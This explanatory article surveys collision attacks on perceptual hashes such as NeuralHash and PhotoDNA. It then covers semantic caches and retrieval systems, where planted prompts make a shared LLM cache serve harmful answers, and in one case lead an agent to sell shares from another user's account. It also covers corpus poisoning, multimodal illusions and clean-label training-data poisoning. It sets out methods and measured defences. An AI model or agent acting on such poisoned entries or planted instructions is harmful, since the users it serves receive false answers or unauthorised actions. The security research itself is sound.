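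Suppose a toy version has only two features, z₁ and z₂, and its table computes z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ and −z₁. The features (2, −1) give 1, 3 and −2, so the hash is 110. The features (3, 1) give 4, 2 and −3, so the hash is again 110. All pairs of features whose three results have the same signs get the same hash.

The real table turns 128 numbers into 96, so its null space has at least 32 dimensions, and the features can move along any of them without changing any bits. Doubling all the features also leaves the bits unchanged, because the 96 numbers keep their signs.

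The system then compares the hash with a list of hashes of known images. An attacker can try to cause two kinds of error. In a forced collision, a harmless image matches the list, which could flag an innocent user or flood reviewers with false alarms. In evasion, a listed image no longer matches and escapes detection.

Apple withdrew its plan after criticism over privacy and security. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that the network is still on Apple's devices for an undisclosed purpose. Apple's current child-safety feature instead looks for nudity in a child's messages and sends nothing to Apple, according to the company's *Expanded Protections*. Hundreds of technology companies do match images against lists, using a Microsoft fingerprint called PhotoDNA that doesn't involve a neural network, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report.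 They also note that the British government and the European Union have proposed scanning content on people's own devices before it is encrypted.

### From extraction to natural collisions

In mid-August 2021, the GitHub user Asuhariet Ygvar posted a reconstruction of NeuralHash, with instructions for extracting the network from Apple's operating systems. Another user, Cory Cornelius, soon produced two images with the same hash, according to a news report quoted by OSNews. Apple said the extracted version was not the final one.

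Those images were artificial. Within days, the computer-vision company Roboflow (2021) looked for collisions among the 1,431,168 photographs of ImageNet. Excluding identical files, it found 595 matches. Most were correct, such as two versions of one photo with different watermarks. But a photo of a nail had the same hash as one of a ski, and a photo of a hatchet had the same hash as one of a nematode worm.

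If NeuralHash spread images evenly over all 2⁹⁶ possible hashes, two such pairs would be astonishing. A collection of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair would match with probability 2⁻⁹⁶. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 × 2⁻⁹⁶ ≈ (1.02 × 10¹²) / (7.9 × 10²⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so collisions appear much sooner than most people expect. This is called the birthday paradox. Even so, an evenly spread 96-bit hash would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ images before a collision became likely, far more than 1.4 million.

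The two pairs prove that NeuralHash doesn't spread photographs evenly. Nobody should expect it to, since it must give similar pictures similar hashes. The size of the gap is more informative. Two matches in about a trillion pairs is the rate of an evenly spread hash with only 39 bits. With just two examples, the estimate could easily be off by a few bits, but not by 57. (Roboflow gives the rate as 2 in 2 trillion, which counts every pair twice.)

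Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a much higher collision rate for faces. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities and found 12 collisions between clearly different pictures, the first after about 70,000 images. The rate per pair is roughly 300 times the ImageNet rate, and is what an evenly spread hash of about 31 bits would produce. They found no collisions among the same number of photographs without people. NeuralHash gives faces similar hashes, and many of its bits are unbalanced for them, with 30 of the 96 equal to 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. Heavy blurring, which criminals may use to hide a face, raised the number of collisions to 270. Apple reproduced all these results.

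NeuralHash also missed about two thirds of the near-duplicates in the same collection when a match required all 96 bits to agree. Allowing a few bits to differ would catch more but also create more false matches. PhotoDNA, which compares fingerprints by distance, has the same trade-off. At a strict threshold, it produced one false match among the faces and missed 24% of the near-duplicates. At a looser threshold, it produced 32 false matches and missed 18%.

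### Why a collision is not a false accusation

The ImageNet search compared every photo with every other photo. Apple's system would have compared each upload only with the list, so the risk of a false match for each photo grows with the list's length. Apple (2021) tested 100 million photographs against a real list and found three false matches, but did not give the list's length. At the ImageNet rate, a list of about 15,000 hashes would produce three false matches in 100 million photos, and a list of a million would produce about two per million photos.

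Apple planned to act on an account only after about 30 matches. It chose that threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion, assuming one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate it had measured. The arithmetic is correct if false matches are independent. An account with five million photos would then have five false matches on average, and its chance of reaching 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

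Even the collision rate for faces wouldn't defeat the threshold by itself. Suppose the list had 100,000 entries, and both the list and a user's photos were as alike as the celebrity faces. About one photo in 17,000 would match falsely, so someone with 20,000 photos would expect roughly one false match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's large-scale figures are higher, with about 5% of faces colliding in a collection of 100 million. But that 5% includes every image that matches *any* other image in the collection, so it is not the share of uploads that would match a shorter list.

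Apple's argument is weakest where it assumes that false matches are independent. Photos taken seconds apart have similar hashes by design, so if one falsely matches the list, several others may too. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a critique of Apple's calculations, also objects that Apple disclosed almost nothing about its test photos, and that NeuralHash may produce false matches more often for some kinds of image than for others. The results for faces support this second objection. They don't give the true false-alarm rate, though, because celebrity portraits are unusually uniform and no outsider has tested the hash on the real list.

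### Forcing a match with the weights

An attacker can choose which hash to match rather than rely on an accidental collision. Struppek and colleagues tested this with full access to the network. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the secret list. Then, for each of 10,000 other photographs, they chose the dog hash closest to the photograph's own hash as the one to match.

Write yᵢ for the i-th of the 96 numbers before it becomes a bit, and let sᵢ be +1 if the target bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The attack uses gradients to adjust the pixels and reduce the average of

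max(0, −sᵢyᵢ).

Each number with the wrong sign adds its distance from zero to the first term, and numbers with the right sign add nothing. If the target bit is 1, for example, yᵢ = −0.3 adds 0.3 and yᵢ = 0.8 adds 0. A second term penalises visible changes to the picture.

The attack matched all 96 bits for 90.81% of the photographs, after about 1,190 steps on average. The altered photos averaged 0.965 against their originals on SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Most had patches of discoloration, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

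Choosing the closest of 20,580 hashes made the task easier. If the hashes were evenly spread, the closest would differ from the starting photo's hash in about 28 bits, compared with 48 for one picked at random. An attacker who knows only a single listed hash can get much the same advantage by trying thousands of harmless photos and starting from the one whose hash is closest to it.

The attacker needs to know a listed hash. Apple encrypted the list on the device so that users couldn't read it, but anyone who has an illegal image on the list can compute its hash, according to the security blog Educated Guesswork. Encrypting the list is therefore more likely to stop casual pranksters than people who trade such images.

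### Escaping a match

Evasion is easier than forcing a match, because any sufficiently different hash will do. Struppek and colleagues reversed the search to move each photograph's hash away from its original value. They changed at least one bit of the hash for all 10,000 photographs, in about five steps each and with edits that people could hardly see. When they limited themselves to altering a few pixels, they still succeeded for 98.21% of the photographs, changing 21.5 pixels on average.

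Changing one bit of the fingerprint evades detection only if the system requires an exact match. But tolerating a few wrong bits would not have stopped this attack, which also succeeded on every photo when more than half of the bits had to change. The altered photos still scored 0.96 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1.

An attacker with no access to the network can change an image's fingerprint with an ordinary image editor. Across 1.28 million photos, flipping the picture left to right changed an average of 29% of the bits in its NeuralHash fingerprint. Rotating it by one degree changed more than 5%, and moderate compression changed about 2%. The recipient of a flipped picture can recover the original by flipping it back.

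Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, found a more subtle attack that doesn't require the weights. Their attacker only needs to be able to compute the hashes of chosen images. They blended pairs of pictures pixel by pixel,

αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂,

and gradually changed α from 0 to 1. In an ideal hash, the result would look unrelated to both pictures until the blend was almost identical to one of them. NeuralHash instead changed gradually. As the share of a picture in the blend grew, the number of bits that the blend shared with it rose roughly in a straight line.

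An attacker can evade detection by mixing a little of any other picture into an image. Bhatia and Meng searched for the smallest amount that changed the hash and found one for all 10,000 pairs they tried, with an average SSIM of 0.981. In one example, a photo of a petrol pump looked the same with 5% of a cassette player mixed in, but its hash was different. They counted any change in the hash as a success, so the result is weaker against a system that tolerates several wrong bits.

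They also tried to force matches by mixing 250 photographs in different proportions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters its best candidates, searched for the mixture whose hash was closest to a target. It ran for 50 rounds on each of 150 targets and never matched one exactly. The average similarity was still about six standard deviations above chance, or about 77 of the 96 bits if each bit behaved like a coin flip. Access to the weights therefore helps an attacker a lot in forcing collisions but only a little in evading detection.

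As a fix, Bhatia and Meng propose scrambling the finished hash with standard cryptography. This would hide how close two hashes are, information their genetic algorithm relies on. It would not remove exact collisions, because identical hashes remain identical after the same scrambling.

### Apple's further checks

The threshold of 30 matches also protects against forged images. Below it, Apple's servers could not decrypt or even count the matches. An attacker would have to get about 30 forged pictures into a victim's iCloud library, so a single image shared widely online would not get anyone flagged.

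Once an account exceeded the threshold, the servers could decrypt a small copy of each matching picture and compare it with the list using a second, independent hash. In a passage quoted by Educated Guesswork, Apple said it had chosen this hash to reject images altered to fool NeuralHash. Only pictures that matched again would go to human reviewers, who had to confirm the match before Apple disabled the account and reported it.

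Together, these checks work well against the simplest version of the attack. A forged picture of a protest march or a cat would have to fool a second network the attacker had never seen, and then a person. The second hash also protects reviewers from having to examine large numbers of forgeries, but its strength depends partly on secrecy. Roboflow noted at the time that nobody knew how hard it would be to fool both hashes at once, and warned against a design that would fail if the second hash leaked. An attacker might also start from a legal picture that looks ambiguous at low resolution, which would leave more to the reviewer's judgement.

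None of these checks helps against evasion, because they apply only to pictures that NeuralHash has matched and so miss any picture altered to avoid a match. If the scanner runs on the user's own device, an attacker can also test each altered version there before uploading it.

Keeping the hash secret on a server offers some protection, but it may not last. Researchers have long been able to run PhotoDNA using leaked code, and *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes attacks that use knowledge of how PhotoDNA works.

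### CertPHash: training a hash with guarantees

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a hash with mathematical guarantees. They trained new networks to imitate the outputs of existing hashes, and also penalized the networks for being easy to evade and for giving different images similar hashes.

The guarantee against evasion comes from tracking ranges instead of single values. Suppose the toy layer that adds two pixels receives (3, 5), and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 1. The sum then lies between 6 and 10. The software carries such ranges through every layer to the final hash. If every hash in the resulting range still matches the original, no change within that limit can evade detection.

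Yang and colleagues could guarantee this for every test image in a set of everyday photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, as long as no colour value changed by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For a similar network trained on examples of attacks, they could guarantee it for 0.01% of the images. The guarantee doesn't cover flips, rotations or larger changes, which they tested separately.

CertPHash also includes a certificate against collisions, but it is much more limited. It works backwards from a hash to a region guaranteed to contain every input with a matching hash. If the regions for two images don't overlap, no single input can match both. Yang and colleagues tested this only on handwritten digits, using a small network, and reported that 95.41% of the test images were free of potential collisions. They compared the test images only with each other, so the certificate does not cover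 an attacker who starts from some other picture.

Another restriction makes the 95% figure hard to interpret. To stay manageable, the calculation covered only inputs within 96 of the original at every pixel. Two such regions can't overlap if the original images differ by more than 192 at any pixel, regardless of the network. Black-and-white digits usually differ by more than that somewhere. Yet the two comparison networks scored 0%, so the actual check may differ from the description.

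Yang and colleagues tested CertPHash on photographs but have no certificate for them. Their forced-collision attack succeeded 89.75% of the time on an ordinary network and 18.69% of the time on the most robust version of CertPHash. The network trained on attack examples was almost as robust, with the attack succeeding 21.73% of the time. CertPHash therefore makes forced collisions between photographs harder but doesn't rule them out.

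### DualShield: protecting an existing hash

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, add protection around an existing hash without retraining it. Their method, DualShield, dates from August 2026 and has two parts:

- *Before publication,* it slightly alters the original picture so that later copies will match it more securely. The altered picture is the only one the public sees.
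- *During matching,* it adds random noise to both the original and the uploaded picture, compares them, and repeats this thousands of times. The majority decides whether they match.

Averaged over eight hashes and three attack sizes, the success rate of white-box evasion fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. The noisy comparisons alone reduced it to 43.8%. Success rates varied widely between hashes and between attacks. The smallest attacks, which change colour values by about 12 on the 0-to-255 scale, almost never succeeded. The largest, which change them by about 52, succeeded 30.8% of the time, but they visibly damage the picture.

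| Hash | White-box evasion, before → after | Mild ordinary edits that escape, before → after | Unrelated pairs that match, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralHash | 100% → 20.6% | 0% → 7.7% | 0% |
| SSCD | 100% → 3.3% | 0.5% → 23.6% | 0% |
| SimDINO | 100% → 43.7% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 0% |
| CertPHash, PhotoDNA version | 94.2% → 0% | 0.8% → 0.3% | 5.7% |
| CertPHash, PDQ version | 94.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% |

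The last row shows why a low evasion rate means little on its own. This version of CertPHash, which imitates Meta's fingerprint PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated photographs, with or without DualShield, possibly because Yang and colleagues had trained it on handwritten digits. Without this version, the average still falls by a similar amount, from 99.2% to 13.5%.

DualShield had a different drawback with SSCD, a network for detecting copied images. It made SSCD much harder to attack deliberately, but SSCD then missed nearly a quarter of copies with mild everyday edits, mainly cropping and rotation. For some hashes, altering images before publication also visibly changed their texture.

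DualShield comes with a guarantee too. If at least a share p of the noisy comparisons agree, no change to the uploaded picture smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the decision, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and 5,000 comparisons that all agree, statistics support a p of about 0.9986, which gives R ≈ 0.299. Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly that, so the figure mostly reflects how many comparisons Sun and colleagues ran. It is also very small. Spread over a 512 × 512 colour image, it allows a change of less than a tenth of one brightness level per colour value. The protection against larger attacks is an experimental result.

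DualShield suits a photo agency or a social network better than a list of abuse images. Its first part works only if the platform can alter a picture before anyone else has a copy. Abuse images are typically already circulating when an organisation adds them to a list, so only the noisy comparisons would help, and the attacker would start from an unprotected original.

DualShield also defends only against evasion. Sun and colleagues left tests of forced collisions for future work. They did check for accidental collisions, comparing 2,000 random pairs of photographs per hash to make sure that the defence didn't simply match everything. They found none for NeuralHash, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700. At that rate, checking an upload against a list of 100,000 images would produce more than a hundred false matches.

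## Can collisions hijack caches and search systems that match by embedding?

Collisions can hijack caches and search systems that rely on embedding similarity alone. In the main tests, an ordinary user of a shared cache planted answers that the cache returned in response to other people's questions more than three quarters of the time. Similar methods push planted documents to the top of search results, or make a picture match an unrelated sound or text. A cache can prevent most of these attacks by keeping users' entries separate or by checking the stored text before it reuses an answer.

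### How a semantic cache reuses answers

A semantic cache compares the embedding E(q) of each new question q with the embeddings of stored questions. If the closest stored question, k, has a similarity of at least τ, the cache returns the answer to k without calling the language model. Otherwise, the language model answers q, and the cache stores the question and answer.

Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8, so they are about 37 degrees apart. A cache with a threshold of τ = 0.8, a common choice, accepts any vector within that angle of a stored one.

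The cache saves more when the threshold is lower. AWS's *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache* reports a test of such a cache on 63,796 chatbot questions, including many reworded versions. At τ = 0.75, the cache answered 90.3% of them and cut costs by 86%, and 91.2% of the reused answers were correct. At τ = 0.99, it answered only 23.5%, and the share of correct answers rose only to 92.1%.

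These accuracy figures may not carry over to other caches. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed the same collection of questions with a different embedding model, e5, at τ = 0.90. They counted only 15.8% of the matches as valid, whereas AWS counted 92.3% at that threshold. Part of the gap probably comes from their stricter definition of a valid match, which required the collection to list both questions as equivalent. A similarity of 0.90 also means different things in different embedding models. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) tested two methods designed to keep errors below a chosen limit on the same questions. With a limit of 1%, these methods could reuse answers for only about 7% to 9% of the questions.

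### Planting an answer for someone else

An attacker needs a prompt that makes the language model write a harmful answer and whose embedding is close enough to that of the victim's question for the cache to match the two. The attacker sends this prompt like any other user, and the cache stores the model's answer. Anyone who later asks the victim's question receives the harmful answer. The language model would have distinguished the two prompts, but it doesn't run when the cache finds a match.

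Zhang and colleagues search for text to append to a harmful instruction, using a public embedding model as a substitute for the cache's unknown one. One version of the attack tests each candidate on the real cache, which is slow because every failed attempt stays in the cache until it expires. The other uses the substitute to discard weak candidates and tests only the rest on the real cache.

They ran their main test on their own equipment with GPTCache, an open-source cache, at τ = 0.8. The victims' questions were 50 ordinary questions from a public collection. The attack prompts came from a set of 4,185 written by GPT-5.2, some of which asked for account details or unauthorised payments. The slower version of the attack hijacked 86.9% of the questions, and 81.1% of all questions received an answer that followed the attacker's instruction. For the faster version, the figures were 83.1% and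 77.1%. Without an attack, none of the questions matched a malicious entry. Results were similar on a cache that stores the model's internal states and compares short strings of bits, much as image-fingerprinting systems do. There, the slower version hijacked 85.8% of the questions.

The 86% average for the slower version depends on a favourable choice of substitute model. In a separate test of four public embedding models, the attack succeeded 92% to 94% of the time when the substitute and the target were the same model. The rate was 86.9% with BGE as the substitute and E5 as the target, the pair used in the main test. This was the highest rate for any two different models. For eight of the twelve pairings of different models, the rate was only 50% to 60%. An attacker who guesses the embedding model wrongly should therefore expect to succeed about half the time, but can try again.

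The consequences can be worse for an agent, a language model that uses software tools, because the cache may return an action instead of text. In a test on a public set of tool-use tasks, also run on the researchers' own equipment, 90.6% of attempts produced a match. The agent's rate of choosing the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and its rate of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The paper's formula defines the figures measured during the attack as the rate of choosing the *attacker's* tool, but that would contradict the high match rate.) Zhang and colleagues also built a financial agent and planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a second user asked about market news, the agent placed the order from that user's account. This was a single constructed case, with no success rate reported.

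### Tests on cloud services

Zhang and colleagues also attacked caches built with two cloud providers' tools, and hijacked 80.6% of questions on AWS and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure.

A much simpler attack works about as well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, start the malicious prompt with the victim's question, then add an instruction or false background. Because the prompt repeats the question, it usually stays within the similarity threshold without any search for a colliding text. On AWS, Azure and Alibaba's cloud, this succeeded in 76% to 93% of attempts, depending on the provider and the wording.

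The attack can work even when the victim words the question differently than the attacker expected. In GPTCache, a planted entry captured 95.7% of reworded versions of the question. Entries that Wu and colleagues optimised with full knowledge of the embedding model captured only 70.0%, because they fitted the original wording too closely.

These tests used the providers' software, but probably not a product with real customers. AWS's *Build a read-through semantic cache with Amazon OpenSearch Serverless and Amazon Bedrock* is a blueprint that customers deploy themselves, and Microsoft has customers connect their own database. Wu and colleagues simulated the other users with questions from public datasets. The results show that caches with these settings are vulnerable, but not how many companies use such settings.

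Real traffic would also make the attack harder to sustain. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, and Wu and colleagues used the same limit on the other two services, so an attacker has to keep resending the prompt. The planted question also has to be closer to the target than any genuine question in the cache, because the cache returns only the closest match. In tests on GPTCache, the attack succeeded less often as the other stored questions became more similar to the target. The most valuable target is a question that many people are asking, but the cache is likely to contain genuine versions of it already.

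A strict threshold helps against the simple attack. On GPTCache, the attack's success rate hardly changed until the threshold passed 0.95, then dropped sharply. Microsoft advises customers to start with a score of 0.05, where lower scores mean closer matches. If that score is one minus the cosine, it corresponds to a threshold of 0.95, much stricter than the 0.8 that Wu and colleagues used on Azure.

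### Does matching similar questions rule out collision resistance?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent. A semantic cache needs locality, meaning that similar questions match, whereas a cryptographic hash relies on even the smallest change to the input scrambling the output. Loosening the match lets the cache answer more questions but also makes it easier to attack.

They support the argument with a lemma about wrong answers. Let h be the share of queries that hit, meaning that the cache returns a stored answer. Then

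Pr(wrong answer | hit) ≥ 1 − Pr(stored answer suits the query) / h.

Suppose that 60% of queries hit, but the stored answer suits only 50% of all queries. Of 1,000 queries, 600 hit, and at most 500 of those can receive a suitable answer. At least 100 of the 600 must therefore receive a wrong one, which is one in six:

1 − 0.5/0.6 = 1/6.

The lemma is correct, but it supports the argument only weakly. It is based only on counting answers, not on embeddings or attackers, so it would apply equally to a cache that chose its matches at random. It also gives no information when the cache is selective. If only 40% of queries hit, the bound is 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25, so every reused answer could be correct.

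Locality rules out collision resistance in the cryptographic sense, because a useful cache has to match some pairs of different questions. But it doesn't have to match a harmless question with a malicious one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, describe an ideal cache that accepts exactly those questions for which the stored answer is valid. Such a cache would match differently worded versions of a question and no other questions.

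An embedding model is trained to place texts on the same subject close together, so adding a condition to a question may barely move its vector, even though it completely changes the correct answer. If an unsuitable cached question scores higher than a suitable one, any similarity threshold that accepts the suitable question also accepts the unsuitable one. A better method of comparing the two vectors can help, but it can't recover information that neither vector contains.

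Ordinary business questions can also cause false matches. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for company data, where two questions may differ only in the quarter they ask about. In a test of 200 questions, all 146 that should not have matched anything passed the embedding threshold. Further checks rejected all 146 and accepted 47 of the 54 that should have matched, adding about 20 milliseconds per question.

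### Are these caches insecure by design?

The attacks work against a cache that many people share, that reuses any kind of answer, and that compares only embeddings. A designer can change each of these properties.

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from planting answers for another. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but object that it would leave fewer answers to reuse. Wu and colleagues add that one person rarely asks similar questions twice. Neither group measured how much a company would lose. A company could instead give each group of users, such as a department, its own cache, which protects the group from outsiders. AWS suggests limiting lookups to a user or group, though to personalise answers. Microsoft's examples separate entries by subscription, but this setting is optional, and if an app makes its calls through one subscription, all its users would still share a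 cache.

For risky actions, the cache can require an exact match. The financial agent could still reuse a summary of the news for similar questions, but it would reuse an order to sell shares only if the whole prompt were identical. An attacker would then have to send the victim's own prompt, which contains no malicious instruction. Exact matches may be very rare, so the cache may save little, but that is acceptable for actions such as payments. In a test with 10,000 artificial prompts of similar structure, *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) found that, when no prompt was repeated, an exact-match cache never reused an answer. GPTCache reused some, but all were wrong.

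A third option is to keep the shared cache and check each match a second time. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared several such checks on about 2,400 planted entries, setting each to reject about 5% of legitimate matches.

| Check | Blocks optimised added text (Zhang and colleagues) | Blocks added false answers (Wu and colleagues) | Blocks fluent rewordings (Zhang, Yao and colleagues) | Added time per match |
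| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | none |
| Secret text added before embedding | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% | none |
| Comparing the start of a fresh answer | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 108.5 ms |
| Asking a language model to judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| Deleting parts of the stored question | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

The original attack is the easiest to stop. A stricter threshold alone blocked 95.5% of its entries while rejecting only 5% of legitimate matches. Salting, which adds secret text to every question, blocked all of the attack's entries. Zhang and colleagues had found that salting reduced the hijacking rate by at most 21 percentage points, but the later test also adjusted the threshold after salting, which may explain much of the difference. Both methods are far less effective against fluent prompts, because these really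 are similar to the victim's question.

Asking a language model to judge each match works better, but it takes over four seconds, longer than many answers take to write. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) avoids the delay by running such a check after the user has received a reply. A wrong approval can still affect later users.

### Checking the stored text

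The last check in the table uses the fact that a planted question usually consists of the victim's question plus something extra. Suppose a user asks for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and the closest stored text is the same question followed by a false claim that the Matterhorn is the tallest. The cache deletes different parts of the stored text and compares each shortened version s with the new question:

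gain = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)).

If the full stored text scores 0.90 and the question without the false claim scores 0.98, removing the claim raises the similarity by 0.08. Deleting part of a normal rewording usually lowers the similarity, so a clear gain is suspicious.

But deleting a harmless "please answer briefly" also produces a gain. The cache therefore also checks whether the deleted part influenced the stored answer, for example because "Matterhorn" appears in the deleted part and the answer but not in the new question. With the first test alone, the cache rejected 48% to 94% of legitimate entries that contained such harmless instructions, compared with 6% to 13% with both tests. The check is fast because the cache computes the embeddings of the shortened versions in advance, but each entry needs 11 to 104 kilobytes of extra storage.

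The defence also held up fairly well against attackers who knew about it. It cut the success rate of one attack, which searched for prompts that would survive the deletions, from 26.2% to 2.5%. It cut the success rate of a stronger attack, which used gradients and the victim's exact question, from 58.7% to 8.7%. To hide the extra text, an attacker has to blend it into the question, and the language model then often ignores it. The method assumes that the stored text includes everything the attacker wrote, and that the model answers every plain rewording of the question correctly. If the model answered a rewording incorrectly, an attacker could plant that mistake without adding any text.

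*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer instead. When a question matches, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the cache compares them with the start of the stored one. In the paper's own tests, planted answers matched 80% to 97% of the time without this check and 0% to 14% with it, depending on the attack. The cache still reused 93% of legitimate answers and kept an estimated 73% to 97% of its savings. These results are much better than those in the table, probably because the planted answers were different. Liang and colleagues planted advertisements, refusals and malicious links, which look nothing like the real answer. In the later comparison, many planted answers were wrong facts in similar wording.

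Liang and colleagues prove that their check detects an attack with high probability under two conditions: the planted answer must differ substantially from the genuine one, and the difference must already show near the start. The second condition is demanding for long answers. Their theorem requires the number of compared tokens, k, to satisfy

k > n − ⌊log_ε C⌋,

where n is the length of the shorter answer, ε describes how quickly the difference may shrink as tokens are cut off, and C how far apart the full answers are. With ε = 0.99 and C = 0.5, for example, the last term is 68, so the cache would have to compare at least 233 tokens of a 300-token answer. In just over half of their test pairs, at least one answer was no longer than 20 tokens, so the problem rarely arose. When they told the model to give the correct answer first and add the malicious part afterwards, 17% of attempts succeeded.

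The evidence supports the conclusion that a shared semantic cache can't safely rely on an embedding threshold alone, but not that every semantic cache is insecure by design. Microsoft now warns its customers that a semantic cache may return incorrect, outdated or unsafe responses, and tells them to add safeguards.

### Planted documents in search results

Attacks on search came before attacks on caches. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) used gradients to generate texts that language models rated as similar to an unrelated text. These texts, a form of invariance-based adversarial example, fooled systems for ranking documents, recognising paraphrases, suggesting replies and summarising articles. Some were fluent enough to pass a filter for unnatural language.

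Many search systems now embed every passage in a collection, embed the user's query, and return the passages with the most similar embeddings, often for a language model to read before it answers. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) defines corpus poisoning as an attack on such systems in which the attacker adds a small number of passages designed to rank highly for certain queries. These systems usually have no fixed similarity threshold, so a planted passage has to score higher than the genuine ones.

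One planted passage can match many queries. If all the vectors have length 1, the average similarity between a passage a and the queries q₁, …, qₙ is

(1/n) Σ a·qᵢ = a·q̄,

where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. An attacker can therefore aim at this single average. For example, the queries (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of only 0.6 to each other. A passage that points in the direction of their average, (0.8, 0.4), has a similarity of 0.89 to both.

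*TROPT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for this kind of text search, tests the method on a collection of about 8 million passages. The attack optimised ten malicious passages using 61 queries about Harry Potter and was tested on 62 others on the same subject. It targeted E5, an open embedding model, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is available only through a paid service. The planted passages reached the top results for most queries. An attacker therefore needs neither the model's weights nor the exact queries, at least for a narrow subject. Covering a random sample of queries on all subjects with ten passages would be much harder, because the queries' vectors point in very different directions.

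Attackers don't even need sample queries. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) starts from existing documents and creates new ones with different words but similar embeddings. The new documents make no sense to a reader, but they are difficult to detect with a filter that measures how predictable the words are. In preliminary tests, training the search model on such documents made the attack less successful without making ordinary searches worse.

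A high rank in search results gives the attacker less control than a cache match, because a cache returns the planted answer directly. A language model that answers from search results is also given other passages and may not use the false one. The attacker must also be able to add documents, which is easy on the open web but harder in a company's internal handbook. But a planted document doesn't expire after 10 seconds and can remain until someone removes it.

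### Pictures and sounds that match unrelated text

Some embedding models place several kinds of input in a shared space. ImageBind, for example, gives a photograph of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog" similar embeddings. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes how an attacker can slightly alter a picture or recording so that its embedding matches that of an unrelated input of another kind. The attack worked on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which are open models, and on Amazon's Titan, whose weights are not public.

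The attacker doesn't need to know what the system will do with the embedding, because the match occurs in the embedding itself. A classifier that compares a picture with a list of labels may choose the wrong label, a search engine may return the wrong recording, and a generator may describe or draw the wrong subject. The attack misled all these kinds of systems. The recent attacks on multimodal assistants rely on the same idea.

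One defence tries to remove the alteration before the system uses the picture. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to reconstruct several versions of the input, then combines their results. The reconstruction tends to keep the visible content and lose the small, carefully chosen changes. On ImageBind, this reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The result is most convincing for attackers who are unaware of the defence, since others could try to find changes that survive the reconstruction.

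## How do near-collisions poison training data?

A classifier that learns a label for one image tends to give the same label to other images with similar features. An attacker can exploit this by adding an ordinary-looking training example whose features nearly match those of an image the attacker wants misclassified. The trained classifier then gives that image the example's label. The attack works well when the victim builds on a fixed feature extractor that the attacker also has. It succeeds much less often when the victim uses a network the attacker doesn't know or trains every layer.

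### Clean-label poisoning

Many developers collect training images from the web and have people label them. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker doesn't control the labels but posts a slightly altered picture of a dog, which a labeller correctly marks "dog". A classifier trained on this picture then labels one particular picture of a fish "dog", although the attacker never altered the fish picture. The poisoned image changes the model's weights, whereas a planted search document misleads a model only when the model reads it. Accuracy on other images barely changes, so ordinary tests don't reveal the attack.

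Shafahi and colleagues make the altered picture, or poison, by minimising

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

- *t* is the target, the image the attacker wants misclassified (the fish).
- *b* is the base, an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants as the wrong answer (the dog).
- *x* is the poison, which starts as a copy of the base.
- *f* gives an image's features at the layer just before the final scores.

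The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image's, so that a labeller still sees a dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. Each iteration takes a gradient step that reduces the first term, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards the base.

Suppose each image has only two features, z₁ and z₂, and the last layer separates dogs from fish with a straight line. The training set has dogs at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and fish at (4, 0) and (4, 1). The line z₁ = 2 leaves the widest gap on both sides. The target fish, which is not in the training set, has the features (3, 2.8), so the classifier labels it correctly.

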